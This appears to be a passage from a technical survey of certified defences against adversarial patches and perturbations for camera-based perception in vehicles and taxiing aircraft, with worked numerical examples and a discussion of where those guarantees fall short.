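*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking from classifiers that give one label per image to those that list several objects, but a car also has to know where the objects are. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) addresses patches that hide objects from a detector. It draws evenly spaced lines across the image, hides the half on one side of each line, and runs the detector on the other half. If a patch leaves some line clear, one of the halves is free of the patch, whatever its shape or size. After removing duplicates, *ObjectSeeker* adds the objects found only in the halves to those found in the full image.

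The certificate applies to one object and one stated set of patches. For every patch in that set, at least one half of the image must be free of the patch and still let the detector find the object. The half can differ from patch to patch. An earlier method, DetectorGuard, had certified about 30% of objects in one standard set of photographs and 10% in another, even when the patch covered only 1% of the image and was far from the object. Xiang and colleagues report improvements over DetectorGuard of 10 to 40 percentage points, with a loss of about 1% in performance on images without a patch.

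This guarantee covers missed obstacles, an error that no value of $E$ can compensate for. But it ensures only that there is a box with the right label that overlaps enough of the object. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels films a car 1.5 metres tall, whose true box is 80 pixels high. The car's distance is 1,000 × 1.5 / 80 = 18.75 metres. A box around only the lower half of the car would satisfy a modest overlap requirement but double the estimated distance to 37.5 metres. A patch could also create false obstacles, because the proof covers only hidden ones.

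### Intervals for distances and positions

Smoothing can give an interval for a number, which is closer to what a filter needs. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, showed that averaging the network's outputs over noisy copies works poorly for this purpose, because a few extreme values can move the average a long way. They used the median instead. For noise $\sigma$ and any perturbation shorter than $r$, the median after the attack stays between two percentiles of the outputs before it:

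$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

For example, when $\sigma=r=0.5$, the 16th and 84th percentiles bound the median. If noisy copies of a camera frame give lane offsets with a median of 0.05 metres, a 16th percentile of −0.15 and an 84th of 0.25, no covered perturbation can shift the median by more than 0.2 metres. If the system used the average instead, and the offset could lie anywhere between −2 and 2 metres, an average of 0.05 would be guaranteed only to stay between −1.3 and 1.4 metres.

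Conversely, if the car receives an attacked frame, the median for the clean frame lies within the percentiles calculated from the attacked frame, so the car can compute the interval while driving. If the ordinary error of the smoothed estimate is at most another 0.2 metres, the designer can set $E=0.4$, well inside the lane filter's 0.9-metre limit.

The percentiles are estimated from a sample, so they need a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, the upper limit is roughly the 877th smallest value rather than the 841st. At 20 frames a second, making 1,000 copies of each frame would require 20,000 network runs per second.

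Chiang and colleagues applied the method to the corner coordinates of detected boxes. They treated the label as a fifth number and certified it only if its lower and upper limits were equal. Different noisy copies can produce different numbers of boxes in different orders, so they sorted the boxes by position or label and filled gaps with infinity. If the detector misses an object too often under noise, the object's interval becomes infinite and it gets no certificate.

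An interval for the corners of the bounding box also gives an interval for distance. In the example with the 1.5-metre car, a certified box height of 72 to 80 pixels means the car is between 18.75 and 20.8 metres away. The same theorem applies to any single number, including the depth at one pixel or one coordinate of an object's pose. However, the illustrated certificates cover perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.36, and changing one channel of one pixel by 0.36 reaches that limit.

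### Why a road patch is harder

Masking could in principle give a bound in metres too. Suppose the estimated lane offset on a clean image is within $e_2$ of the truth whichever two masks hide parts of the road. On an attacked image, the mask that covers the patch then gives offsets that differ by at most $2e_2$ as a second mask moves around. The software can search for any first mask with this property and return the midpoint of its offsets. One of these offsets comes from an image whose second mask covers the patch, so it is within $e_2$ of the truth, and the midpoint is within $e_2$ of that offset. The total error is at most

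$$E=2e_2 .$$

With $e_2=0.4$ metres, the error would stay below 0.8 metres under any patch that fits inside a mask, and the lane filter could still work.

$e_2$ may be large. The road patches that Sato and colleagues tested on recorded drives were up to 36 metres long. A mask large enough to cover one would hide most of the lane lines that the network uses, and training cannot enable it to measure hidden lines. A designer would have to rely on the uncovered road further ahead, the car's recent motion, a map or another sensor.

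GUARDIAN certifies the estimate closest to lane position, an aircraft's offset from the runway centreline, against small pixel changes on images of 128 pixels. Sun and colleagues used samples of perception errors to train controllers, including one for lane keeping in the CARLA simulator, but their statistical bounds do not cover attacks.

### Verifying an image-based controller before use

Design-time verification checks, before deployment, whether a vehicle stays safe from every starting position in a given region. This is difficult for camera-based systems because the proof has to cover every image the vehicle might receive from each position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generative network to produce a runway image from an aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers for variation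 in appearance. They joined it to the control network to form a single network that takes these values as input instead of pixels.

The proof then divides positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, bound propagation computes a range that contains the network's output for every image the generator can produce. The vehicle's equations of motion determine which cells it could enter next, and the software repeats the calculation from those cells. In the taxiing example, the controller steers by 0.74° for each metre of estimated offset. If the heading estimate is zero and the offset estimate is between 7 and 10 metres, the steering angle is between 5.2° and 7.4° towards the centreline, and the software uses that range to find the next set of cells.

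This covers whole journeys, which per-image certificates do not. But the theorem does not apply to real runway images with features the generator never produces, such as a printed patch, and possibly glare, tyre marks or snow. Rober and colleagues note that earlier work had guaranteed the safety of the taxiing aircraft's estimator and controller from most starting positions under normal conditions, but their attack on the same system took the aircraft off the runway.

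Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to extend design-time verification to attacked images. According to Rober and colleagues, the method requires a simplified model of the entire loop from camera to motion, which is hard to build for a complicated system.

### What a proof leaves out

Certificates usually bound how much an attack can change a network's estimate, not the estimate's total error. If an estimate is 0.5 metres off on a clean image and an attack can shift it by at most 0.4 metres, it can be off by as much as 0.9 metres under attack. As in GUARDIAN, the designer has to measure the error on clean images separately and add it to the certified bound.

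The proof also holds only for the assumed size, shape and number of patches. In a test of *PatchCleanser* on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2% for one square patch covering 1% of the image. It fell to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area, and to 45.8% for two square patches. *MRCert* reports that neither *PatchCURE* nor a leading smoothing method could certify any 224-pixel image against two patches of 48 pixels or more.

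A fixed patch fills more of the camera frame as a car approaches it. A sticker that fills 0.5% of the frame at 20 metres fills 2% at 10 metres and 8% at 5 metres, so a certificate for patches of up to 2% no longer applies once the car is closer than 10 metres. A classifier that receives only a crop of the sign avoids most of this problem, because the sign and the sticker grow together, but the step that finds and crops the sign then needs its own certificate.

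Failures of statistical certificates also accumulate over repeated frames. At 20 frames a second, an hour of driving contains 72,000 frames. If each frame's interval can fail with a probability of 0.1%, up to 72 will be wrong per hour on average. Reducing this to one expected failure in 1,000 hours would require a failure probability of about one in 72 million per frame, and far more noisy copies than the 1,000 in the example above.
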